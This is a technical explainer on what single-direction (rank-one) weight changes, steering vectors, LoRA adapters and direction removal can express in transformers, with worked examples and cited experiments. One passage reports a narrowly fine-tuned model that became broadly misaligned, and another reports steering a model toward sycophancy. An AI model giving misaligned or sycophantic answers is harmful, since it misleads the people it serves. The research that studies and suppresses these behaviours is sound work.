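# What a Single-Direction Weight Change Can and Cannot Express

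## What is a single-direction weight change?

A single-direction weight change is a small modification of a trained neural network that moves the output of one layer along one fixed line, by a distance that may vary with the input. Researchers study such changes as part of work on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into, say, a chat assistant or a math problem solver. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, often billions of them, but researchers have repeatedly found that a much smaller change is often enough. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, trained only the bias terms of the language model BERT (under 0.1% of its parameters, plus a small output classifier) and averaged 84.2 on the GLUE benchmark of language-understanding tasks, compared with 84.1 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better with larger training sets.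 Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the weights of GPT-3, trained small add-on matrices instead, and found that add-ons of rank one or two could suffice.

A single-direction weight change is enough for some behaviours but not others. Whether it is enough depends on where in the network the change is made and on what comes after it, so the report describes the parts of the network first.

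### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The residual stream starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's contribution stays in that sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

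Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its heads multiplies the residual stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at an earlier position is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each position contributes to the average, and the values determine what it contributes.

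The other kind, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. An up-projection matrix widens the vector, typically to four times its size. A nonlinear function then acts on each number individually. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A down-projection matrix returns the vector to its original width, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that a transformer's query, key, value, output, up- and down-projections all have the form Wx + c, if we ignore normalisation steps. Here W is a matrix of learned weights, x is the input vector, and c is an optional fixed vector called the bias. Each projection is a linear layer, which is the part of the model that a single-direction weight change alters.

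### Rank one in two dimensions

Suppose a linear layer has two inputs, two outputs, no bias, and a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Let the write direction be b = (3, 1) and the read direction be a = (1, −1). Their outer product, b aᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of b times the j-th number of a. Here its rows are (3, −3) and (1, −1). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Both columns of b aᵀ are multiples of b, so it has rank one. Every rank-one matrix is an outer product of two vectors.

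Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (4, −1) and (1, 0), in which nothing looks especially one-dimensional. The structure shows up in what the new matrix does to inputs, since

(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + b(a·x).

The weight change adds b, multiplied by a single number, to the old output. That number is the dot product a·x, which is called the gate.

| Input x | Old output | Gate a·x | New output | Shift |
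|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 1 | (7, 2) | (3, 1) |
| (5, 1) | (7, 1) | 4 | (19, 5) | (12, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (7, 3) | −2 | (1, 1) | (−6, −2) |

Every shift is a multiple of (3, 1). An input at right angles to a, such as (1, 1), is not shifted, and one more than 90 degrees from a is shifted opposite to the write direction. The gate is proportional to the input, so doubling the input doubles the shift, and there is no threshold below which the gate is zero. An update of rank r is a sum of r such outer products, each with its own read direction, write direction and gate.

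### Four kinds of change, by write direction and gate

Several techniques with separate names and literatures turn out to differ mainly in how they set the gate.

| Kind | Write direction | Gate | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift (trained bias or steering vector) | the added vector | the same for every input | output width |
| Rank-one LoRA | b, found by training | a·x, with a found by training | input width + output width |
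| Removal of a direction d | −d | d·(Wx), the amount of d already in the layer's output | output width (W supplies the rest) |
| Keyed edit | wanted output minus present output, for one chosen input pattern | linear in x; equal to 1 at the chosen pattern, small (ideally) elsewhere | input width + output width |

The residual stream of the largest GPT-3 model is 12,288 numbers wide, so a square attention matrix in that model holds about 151 million weights. Shifting the matrix's output by a constant takes 12,288 numbers, and a rank-one update to the matrix takes 24,576. A rank-one update to the down-projection takes 61,440 because its input is four times as wide.

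**Constant shifts.** A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest recipe, which takes the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Gradient descent can also find a steering vector. Xu and colleagues write the vector as a change to the bias c, which makes it a very small parameter change. A steering vector and a trained bias are closely matched, but the match depends on where the vector is added. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a trained bias usually acts before the layer's output joins the residual stream and a steering vector acts after, so the two train differently. At some sites, a constant has no effect. For example, adding one to every key in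 an attention head shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Consistent with this, Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that the key biases did not move at all in training, while the query biases were among those that moved most.

A constant vector can be added at only some tokens. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, added a trained vector only at the last token before the model's answer in some experiments, and only at the tokens of a codename in others. The vector was constant, but the experimenters chose where to add it, and a shift that works under those conditions might not work when added at every position.

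**Rank-one LoRA.** LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. A constant factor α/r scales the product, where r is the rank. At rank one, B is a single column, the write direction, and A is a single row, the read direction. Several papers interpret this in much the same way. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each read-write pair as conditional steering, with A detecting a concept in the input and B pushing in response. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts LoRA adapters into steering vectors, and the resulting added term still depends on the input. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) also applies a ReLU to the gates and keeps only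 the few largest. This adds a threshold that plain LoRA lacks, but the result is no longer strictly a weight change, because no fixed matrix added to W reproduces it.

**Removing a direction** d of length one from a vector h means subtracting the part of h that lies along d, which gives h − (h·d)d. If h is a layer's output Wx, this is equivalent to adding −d dᵀW to W. That is a rank-one update with write direction −d and read direction Wᵀd, so once d is chosen there is nothing left to train. If the layer has a bias, its part along d must be subtracted too. In the example above, removing d = (1, 0) sets the first row of W to zero. Unlike the other kinds of change in the table, removal can only cancel the layer's output along d, not add anything new there.

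**Keyed edits.** Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use a rank-one update to change a single fact, for example to make a model output "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle. They treat the down-projection of one MLP as a memory. Its input vector is a key, which represents the subject, and its output vector is a value, which represents the recalled information. These are not the keys and values of attention. The researchers compute k\* by averaging the key over short random texts that end with the subject's name, then search for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer. The write direction is v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the desired and current outputs. The read direction is C⁻¹k\*, where C describes how inputs to that layer usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text, and a scaling factor sets the gate to exactly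 1 at k\*. The update has the same algebraic form as a rank-one LoRA, but its read direction comes from a formula intended to leave other subjects unchanged.

### One direction per layer, or one in the whole model

Papers use "rank-1" and "steering vector" for interventions of very different sizes. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained what they call a rank-1 LoRA on a thousand worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. It adapts seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which makes 448 separate read-write pairs, though it has under 0.03% as many parameters as the model. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model scored 23.3%, the adapted model 50.0% and a fully fine-tuned model 60.0%. The adapter therefore achieved about 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and it achieved 86% and 90% of the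 gain on two other benchmarks. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) also trained many directions, with a separate steering vector for each layer. These vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% for full fine-tuning.

These results are impressive, but they don't show what one direction can do. A gate in a late layer responds to the output of the earlier layers, including what their adapters add, so a stack of rank-one updates can compute things that no single update could. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), for example, uses a stricter set-up, with a single rank-one adapter in the whole of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and compares it with rank-32 adapters on all the matrices it targets.

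The nominal rank can also overstate how many directions an adapter uses. Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on one layer of Gemma 3 12B, then collected the vectors that an adapter added at forty token positions, half of them in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, unrelated to the training data. On nearly all the tasks they checked, almost every pair of these vectors lay close to the same line, so the adapter in effect used only one direction.

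The effect of removing a direction depends on how many layers it is removed from. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deletes the same direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write the component back if it is deleted at only one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment on a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning and gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Deleting one direction at layer 24 alone reduced that to 4%, and deleting it at every layer reduced it to 0.25%. Which direction an author means also matters. The deleted direction was the difference between average activations, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction that the rank-one adapter wrote (cosine 0.04, where 1 would mean identical). A model's behaviour can evidently depend on a direction that the weight change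 barely writes to, presumably because later layers convert one into the other.

### Three senses of "express"

The claim that "a single direction cannot express this behaviour" can mean three things, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature seems to come from not distinguishing them.

A behaviour is *expressible at a layer* if the edited layer can produce the desired activations. Whether it can is a matter of linear algebra, and the answer depends on the layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two edits can each produce outputs that the other cannot. Suppose the residual stream carries x and an MLP adds F(x) to it. A change to the MLP's output weights can rescale F(x) but leaves x unchanged. A linear change applied after the addition rescales the sum x + F(x) and cannot treat the two terms differently,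 at least when they lie along the same line.

A behaviour is *expressible in the network* if some setting of the change makes the whole model give the desired outputs, however it produces them. This is a weaker requirement. Suppose a target input, on which the behaviour should change, gives an activation of 4 at the edited layer, and an off-target input, on which it should not, gives 1. A constant shift of 2 turns these into 6 and 3. The shift fails at the layer because it moves both inputs by the same amount. But if the next layer computes ReLU(h − 5), where h is the activation, the shift raises the result for the target from 0 to 1 and leaves it at 0 for the off-target input, so the model's output changes only for the target.

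*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one hidden layer and random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on a compact set by learning only its hidden biases, provided the layer is wide enough. These biases form a single vector, so learning them amounts to adding a constant shift before the nonlinearity. The proof uses this shift to switch off all but a few useful hidden units. The required width is enormous and can grow to suit the function, and the paper presents the theorem as an existence result, not a scaling result. Because a language model's width is fixed, the theorem rules out a general impossibility but does not show that a constant shift can produce any particular behaviour in any particular model.

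A behaviour is *found by training* if optimisation arrives at a setting that produces it. Williams and colleagues tested this separately, with 32,000 hidden units and seven image-classification tasks, and bias training came close to full training on most of them. But training can also miss a behaviour that an adapter is able to express. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to predict the outputs of functions hidden behind codenames, then asked the model to describe those functions. It could do so with an adapter on one early layer, but almost never with adapters on every layer, even though setting all but one of those to zero gives the one-layer adapter. Wang and colleagues guess that the larger adapter overfitted its training examples.

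## What can it not do at the layer where it acts?

An edited layer outputs its old Wx plus a displacement, so its limits depend on which displacements each kind of change can supply.

### Constant shifts preserve differences

Take two inputs whose original outputs are h₁ and h₂. After a constant shift by the vector b,

(h₁ + b) − (h₂ + b) = h₁ − h₂,

so the difference between them is the same as before. If a target input and an off-target input had nearly identical activations at this layer, they still do, and no choice of b will pull them apart.

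Any nonzero constant shift b also moves off-target inputs exactly as far as target inputs, whatever its strength.

At its last step, a language model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix U to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. If we ignore the final normalisation step, a shift b at that point adds Ub to the logits on every input. Suppose this raises the logit for "No" by 2 relative to "Yes". The odds of "No" against "Yes" then grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, on every question. The model now prefers "No" where "Yes" led by 1, but still prefers "Yes" where it led by 5, so the margins the model already had determine which answers change. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that the effect of a shift earlier in the network need not be constant, because later layers process the shift together with an input-dependent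 activation.

### What a linear gate can switch off

A rank-one update can move different inputs by different amounts, but these amounts cannot all be chosen independently. Because the gate is linear, its value for the sum of two inputs is the sum of its values for each input.

If x has d numbers, the inputs with gate zero form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions. A rank-one update can have exactly zero effect on a whole set of off-target inputs and still act on a target t, as long as t is not a linear combination of them. We can build the read direction a by splitting t into s + u, where s is the linear combination of off-target inputs closest to t. The remainder u is at right angles to every off-target input, and it is nonzero because t is not a linear combination of them. Setting a = u/(u·u) gives each off-target input a gate of 0 and the target a gate of 1.

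Let the off-target inputs be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and the target be (1, 1, 1). The recipe gives a = (1, −1, 1), whose dot products with the three inputs are 0, 0 and 1. If the target were instead (1, 2, 1), the sum of the two off-target inputs, its gate would be 0 for any a that gives both off-target inputs a gate of 0.

At most d − 1 linearly independent off-target inputs can have gate zero at once, or 12,287 for a matrix whose input is 12,288 numbers wide. Every token position in every text is a separate input, and one long document can contain more positions than that. If the off-target inputs span the whole space, the only read direction that gives them all a gate of zero is a = 0. With real text, then, it is more realistic to make off-target gates small rather than zero, which is what the formula behind keyed edits is designed to do.

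A target that almost matches a combination of off-target inputs is also a problem, because u is then short and the read direction in the recipe, a, has length 1/|u|. If u has length 0.01, a has length 100, and an unforeseen input that strays by 0.05 along a gets a gate of 5, five times the target's.

### Exclusive-or

If a set of inputs is linearly independent, some read direction gives them any gate values we choose. This is no longer guaranteed when one input is a linear combination of the others. Exclusive-or is the standard example. Suppose two numbers in the layer's input record whether a prompt is in French and whether it is about medicine, and a developer wants a behaviour to switch on for prompts that are French or medical, but not both. The gate should be 1 on (1, 0), 1 on (0, 1) and 0 on (1, 1).

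The first two requirements force a = (1, 1), which makes the gate on (1, 1) equal to 2, so the prompt that should stay put moves twice as far as the two that should move. A least-squares compromise, a = (1/3, 1/3), does little to fix this. It gives gates of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the largest gate is still on the prompt whose gate should be zero.

Adding a constant shift along b does not help. Any gate of the form g(x) = a·x + c satisfies

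g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) = g(0, 0) + g(1, 1),

and the wanted values make the left side 2 and the right side 0. The best gate of this form, again by least squares, is 1/2 on all four inputs, which is just a constant shift.

Increasing the rank of the change does not make exclusive-or possible. For any change ΔW to the matrix, the displacement of (1, 1) is the sum of the displacements of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the change moves each of those by b, it moves (1, 1) by 2b, but exclusive-or requires zero. This limit applies to every linear change, including full fine-tuning of this matrix, so exclusive-or is not a reason to use more directions.

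A linear gate comes closer to some conditions than to others. Suppose the behaviour should switch on only for prompts that are both French and medical. No linear gate is exactly right, because a gate that is 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) is also 0 on (1, 1). But a = (1, 1) gives gates of 1, 1 and 2 on these three inputs, so a later layer could separate the target with a threshold of 1.5. For exclusive-or, where the behaviour should switch on when exactly one of the two features is present, no threshold on the gate works. The gates on (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same total as those on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so if the first two are both above the threshold, the other two cannot both be below it.

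A nonlinearity before the edited matrix can remove the obstacle. Suppose the frozen network already computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, and passes it to the edited matrix as a third input. The read direction a = (1, 1, −2) then gives the right gate in every case, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

| Prompt | Input to the edited matrix | Gate |
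|---|---|---|
| Neither French nor medical | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| French only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Medical only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| French and medical | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The three nonzero inputs are now independent. Whether a rank-one update can express a condition at a given layer therefore depends on what the network has already computed. The down-projection of an MLP is a promising place for the update because its input is wide and comes directly from a nonlinearity. But the frozen MLP must already compute a useful combination, since an update to the down-projection cannot create one in its own input.

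### Several features at once

The gate limits when and how far an input moves, and the write direction limits where it can go. Rank matters for the second limit. Suppose k linearly independent inputs each need a particular displacement, and let D be the matrix whose columns are those displacements. The minimum rank of a weight change that produces them all is the rank of D.

To see why, let X be the matrix whose columns are the inputs, so the requirement is ΔW X = D. Every column of D is then a combination of columns of ΔW, so the rank of ΔW is at least the rank of D. Because the inputs are linearly independent, some matrix X⁺ satisfies X⁺X = I. The change ΔW = DX⁺ then meets the requirement, and its rank is at most the rank of D.

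The rank a weight change needs depends on how many independent directions it must move the output in, not on how many features it acts on. Rank one is enough for a thousand features that should all push the output towards refusal, each by its own amount, because the displacements lie along a single line, but two features that must push the output in unrelated directions need rank two.

A rank-one change can swap two features, even though a swap seems to need rank two. Let W be the identity matrix, so that feature 1 comes out as (1, 0) and feature 2 as (0, 1). Swapping them moves feature 1 by (−1, 1) and feature 2 by (1, −1), which are opposite directions along the same line. With b = (−1, 1) and a = (1, −1), the gate is 1 on feature 1 and −1 on feature 2, and the new matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). When both features are present in equal strength, the gate is 0, which is correct because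 a swap leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

A single-direction weight change cannot cycle three features, turning feature 1 into feature 2, feature 2 into feature 3, and feature 3 into feature 1. The displacements are (−1, 1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). They sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the other two, but no two are multiples of each other. The displacement matrix D therefore has rank two, while a single-direction change has rank one.

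For the three-cycle, the best rank-one change leaves half of the total squared displacement. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along a set of perpendicular input directions. The Eckart–Young theorem states that the best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest singular values, and that its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. For the three-cycle, DᵀD has 2 in each diagonal entry and −1 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the singular values of D are √3, √3 and 0. The total squared displacement is therefore 6, and the best rank-one change leaves 3.

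The two nonzero singular values are equal, so many rank-one changes tie for best. One has a = (1, −1, 0) and b = (−½, 1, −½).

| Feature | Wanted output | Output after the rank-one change | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (½, 1, −½) | ½ |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½) | ½ |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

Feature 1 ends up roughly right, feature 2 ends up halfway between the right answer and a wrong one, and feature 3 doesn't move at all. The figure of one half is an average over three equally common features, and it makes the change look somewhat better than it is. On the input (1, 1, −2) the gate is zero and none of the displacement is applied, so the worst-case error is as large as with no change.

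The same calculation works for any rearrangement of features. The rank needed is the number of features minus the number of cycles, where a feature that stays in place counts as a cycle of length one. Two separate swaps need rank two, and a cycle of ten features needs rank nine.

These bounds apply to one edited matrix. Zeng and Lee (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the ranks add up when several linear layers in a row are edited. Rank-R changes to each of L layers can bring their product as close to a target matrix as a single change of rank RL could, provided that certain matrices along the way are invertible. For example, two rank-one changes can produce the three-cycle. The first swaps features 1 and 2 in one layer, and the second swaps features 1 and 3 in the next, so feature 1 ends as feature 2, feature 2 as feature 3 and feature 3 as feature 1. Zeng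 and Lee extend the result to ReLU networks by choosing biases large enough to keep every ReLU active, which makes the layers behave linearly. They prove that suitable changes exist but do not address whether training finds them. A later section covers experiments on how many directions real fine-tuning needs.

### A gate that barely varies

In practice a rank-one update can come close to being a constant shift. Write μ for the average input to the matrix. Then

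b(a·x) = b(a·μ) + b(a·(x − μ)).

The term b(a·μ) is the same for every input. If the gate varies little compared with its average, the other term is small and the update is nearly a constant shift. *First-Order Steering* converts adapters into steering vectors using a least-squares fit over a set of activations. For a rank-one update, this fit gives exactly b(a·μ), and its mean squared error is |b|² times the variance of the gate.

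Gröger and colleagues measured this split for rank-8 LoRA adapters on 18 language models and 26 benchmarks, usually at the last token of the prompt. The constant part accounted for about 89% of the average squared length of what the adapters added. For a single rank-one update, 89% would mean that the gate's standard deviation is about 35% of its mean, so the gate would vary noticeably but seldom change sign. The rank limit does not explain the large constant part, because when they trained changes with no limit on rank on seven of the benchmarks, the constant part was 95%, compared with 90% for LoRA.

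Training does not explain all of this constancy. When Gröger and colleagues tested LoRA adapters with random weights on the 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the displacement of a typical input had a cosine of 0.84 with the average displacement, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters. Much of the constancy probably comes from the model's activations, which seem to have a large common component that almost any read direction picks up. Training can also produce a gate that varies. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* describes rank-4 adapters trained to label each token of a summary as factual or corrupted. Their read directions separated the two kinds of token, which a constant gate could not have done.

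It is possible to build a near-constant gate by hand, by pointing a along some part of the activation that is large and hardly changes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found numbers of this sort in many models. In LLaMA2-7B, one entry of the residual stream averaged 2,557 across 100 texts with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. When the researchers replaced these massive activations with their averages, the model's performance barely changed, but setting them to zero ruined it. A read direction that picked out this entry and divided it by 2,557 would have a gate of 1, give or take 0.06. (Most matrices read the stream only after a normalisation step, so the real numbers would differ.)

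However, massive activations occur at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and the gate would be close to zero at any other token. Language models also have outlier features, which are large at many tokens, but the definition of an outlier feature doesn't require its value to be constant, and Sun and colleagues found no overlap between outlier features and massive activations in the LLaMA2 models they checked. Attention could partly overcome this limit. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), summarizing earlier work, reports that later positions attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations and receive nearly identical value updates from them. A rank-one change to a value matrix could presumably spread a near-constant shift to these later positions, with a strength that depends on the attention weights.

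The average input μ is a more general target. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) use it to turn a steering vector into a rank-one update with no training. They run the model on completions that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and on completions that do not. The write direction is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length one. For the read direction, they take the singular directions vᵢ of W, flip the sign of each one that points away from μ, and sum them, weighted by their singular values σᵢ. The gate on μ is then the sum of σᵢ|vᵢ·μ|, which is positive.

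That guarantee covers only the average input. For example, if W is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and μ = (3, 1), the read direction is (2, 1) and the gate on μ is 7. The gate on an input of (−1, 1) is −1, so the update pushes that input away from the trait. This limit did not seem to matter much in the experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the update raised a sycophancy score assigned by another language model from 3.6 to 94.6, while ordinary steering raised it to 63.9. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the update scored 89.8 and ordinary steering scored 90.5. Perin and colleagues tuned each method separately, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the gate.

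### Where in the block the change sits

So far "the layer" has meant one matrix. In a transformer, that matrix's output may pass through attention or a nonlinearity before it reaches the residual stream, so a change in the output that starts along one line does not always stay on that line.

In an attention head, the vector that position i adds to the residual stream is W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, where W_V is the value matrix, W_O is the output matrix and αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. Adding b aᵀ to the value matrix changes this vector by

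(W_O b) Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (a·xⱼ).

The sum is a single number, a weighted average of the gates at the positions that i attends to, and W_O b is a fixed vector. So every position in every text moves along the same line. A rank-one change to W_O has the same effect, except that the line runs along b itself. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, proves this for linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax. The result holds for any data.

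The same paper proves that query and key matrices behave differently. A rank-one change to either one alters the attention weights αᵢⱼ, so the head's output moves by some mixture of the value vectors in the current text. Suppose the change transfers 0.2 of the attention weight from one token to another. If those tokens contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output moves by (−0.2, 0.2). In a different text, where the two tokens contribute (0, 1) and (1, 1), it moves by (0.2, 0). The direction of the movement in the residual stream therefore depends on the context, even though the weight change has rank one.

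Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, write out what happens to the attention score when low-rank adapters change both matrices. Up to a scaling constant, the score changes by

q·Δk + Δq·k + Δq·Δk,

where q and k are the original query and key and Δq and Δk are the changes to them. Δq and Δk each stay within the few directions that their adapters allow. Their effect on the score nevertheless depends on both tokens, and the softmax then makes it nonlinear.

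Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so query and key changes can only shift attention among the existing value vectors. They do nothing at the first token of a text, which can attend only to itself. This limit may partly explain a result in the paper *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, where query and key updates needed larger weight changes than value and output updates for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices were trained together, both kinds of update contributed, but their joint effect was not the sum of their separate effects.

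The formula for the value matrix also assumes a single head. Models usually store the value matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and a rank-one update to that matrix gives each head its own slice of b. The heads have different attention weights, so the proportions in which the slices reach the residual stream vary with the input. A rank-one update to the value matrix can therefore write to the stream in as many directions as there are heads, whereas the same kind of update to the output matrix writes in only one.

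The effect of a constant also depends on where it is added. A bias b on the values of one head passes through attention unchanged, because the attention weights sum to one, and becomes the constant shift W_O b. The number of independent directions available to this shift is at most the width of the head, which in the largest GPT-3 model is 128 out of 12,288. A bias on the queries changes the attention scores by an amount that depends on the keys in the text, and a bias before a ReLU has no effect on units that stay switched off. The effects of both therefore already depend on the input by the end of the block. For this reason, Gröger and colleagues distinguish bias training from their own method, which adds one constant vector to the residual stream after each layer.

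In a short lemma, Wu and colleagues compare how training can change a steering vector and a bias. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after a block. A steering vector added at that point has a gradient proportional to g, so training can move it in any direction. For a bias inside the block, they show that the gradient is g multiplied by a matrix that depends on the rest of the block, so it must lie in that matrix's column space. Their formula for the matrix includes a factor Wᵀ that looks like a mistake, because the bias is added after W and the chain rule gives only the derivative of the block's output with respect to the bias. Without that factor, the two gradients still generally differ, but the bias's gradient is restricted to a smaller space only if the matrix lacks full rank. If nothing follows the bias except the addition to the residual stream, the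 two gradients are the same.

The remaining choice is whether to act before or after that addition, known as the skip connection. Adila and colleagues (ICML 2026) compare three places to act around an MLP: its input, its output before the addition, and the residual stream after the addition. Their steering adapters can depend on the activation at the chosen point, often linearly, so they include rank-one updates as well as constant vectors.

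Changing the MLP's input can't reproduce everything that fine-tuning its weights can do. For small changes, fine-tuning alters the MLP's output both by changing the vector m that enters the down-projection and by changing the down-projection's weights by ΔW, which adds (ΔW)m to the output. An adapter at the MLP's input can imitate the first effect but has no counterpart to the second. An adapter at the MLP's output can supply (ΔW)m.

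An adapter at the MLP's output can use only that output. In the extreme case where the down-projection is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every input, and an adapter there can add only a constant. An adapter after the skip connection can still respond to the input. This matters in real models because, across the layers of the Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the whole block's output. For this reason, *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a 2025 blog post from the same group, Sprocket Lab, calls the point after the skip connection the most expressive.

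The drawback, as in the earlier example with x + F(x), is that the adapter receives only the sum. Suppose that, on three inputs, the MLP contributes 1, 0 and 0 to one entry of the residual stream and the skip connection contributes 0, 1 and 1, so the sum is 1 on all three. Doubling the MLP's contribution would mean adding (1, 0, 0) across the three inputs, but a linear adapter after the addition can only add a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The best multiple is 1/3, which leaves two-thirds of the squared error there would be with no adapter.

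Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this. The smallest relative error of a linear adapter after the skip connection, when it tries to reproduce one before it, is

Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²) sin²θᵢ.

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the wanted displacements. The θᵢ are the angles between the patterns of variation across inputs that the displacements require and those present in the residual stream. In the example, the displacements require only the pattern (1, 0, 0) and the residual stream contains only (1, 1, 1), so sin²θ is 2/3. The error is small if the MLP roughly preserves which inputs are close together and which are far apart.

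Adila and colleagues also trained a constant vector and a rank-one adapter at this point in every layer, and compared each with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks. On Gemma 3 1B the adapter's gate helped: the rank-one adapters averaged 1.5 points below full fine-tuning and the constant vectors 4.7 points below. On two larger models the adapters' advantage was a point or less. On Llama 3.2 1B the constant vectors did very slightly better, averaging 2.6 points below full fine-tuning compared with 2.8 for the adapters. This is possible because a linear gate cannot in general reproduce a constant exactly.

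## Can a constant shift still make behaviour depend on the input?

A constant shift can still make behaviour depend on the input, provided the later layers already compute the condition that the behaviour depends on. The shift leaves the differences between inputs' activations unchanged at the layer where it acts, but a later nonlinear unit may respond to the shift on one input and not on another.

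Suppose a number c in the residual stream is 2 when a prompt contains some trigger and 0 when it does not. A unit in the next MLP computes ReLU(c + s − 3), where s is the shift's contribution to that unit. With no shift, the unit outputs 0 on both prompts. With s = 2, it outputs 1 on the prompt with the trigger and still 0 on the other. Any s above 1 and up to 3 gives the same pattern, and a larger s switches the unit on for both prompts. The range of s that works is as wide as the gap between the two values of c, so if c differs only slightly between the prompts, the range is narrow.

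A constant shift can even produce exclusive-or if suitable units follow it, though no linear change to a matrix can express exclusive-or at the layer itself. Let s be the shift, and let n be how many of the two features "French" and "medical" are present in a prompt. Suppose two frozen units compute P = ReLU(n + s − 2) and Q = ReLU(n + s − 3), and the next matrix outputs P − 2Q. When s = 0, the output is 0 for every prompt. When s = 2, the output is 1 if exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

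| Prompt | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither French nor medical (n = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly one of the two (n = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (n = 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Every prompt gets the same shift, with strength s. At s = 1, the output switches on only for prompts that are both French and medical. At s = 2, it switches on only for prompts that are French or medical but not both. The frozen weights contain both conditions, and the strength of the shift determines which one applies.

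More generally, a shift changes which ReLUs are active, and so changes the linear map that the MLP applies to its input. Williams and colleagues observed something similar in recurrent networks, which feed their state back in at each step. With the weights random and frozen, training the biases changed the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the next state responds to small changes in the current one. They also checked whether biases work mainly by switching units off, as their universal-approximation proof assumes. On handwritten digits, a network with 10,000 hidden units reached 93.4% accuracy with trained biases and 91.9% with trained on/off masks over the same weights. The sets of units that the two methods left on overlapped but were not the same, so switching units off probably explains much, but not all, of how trained biases work.

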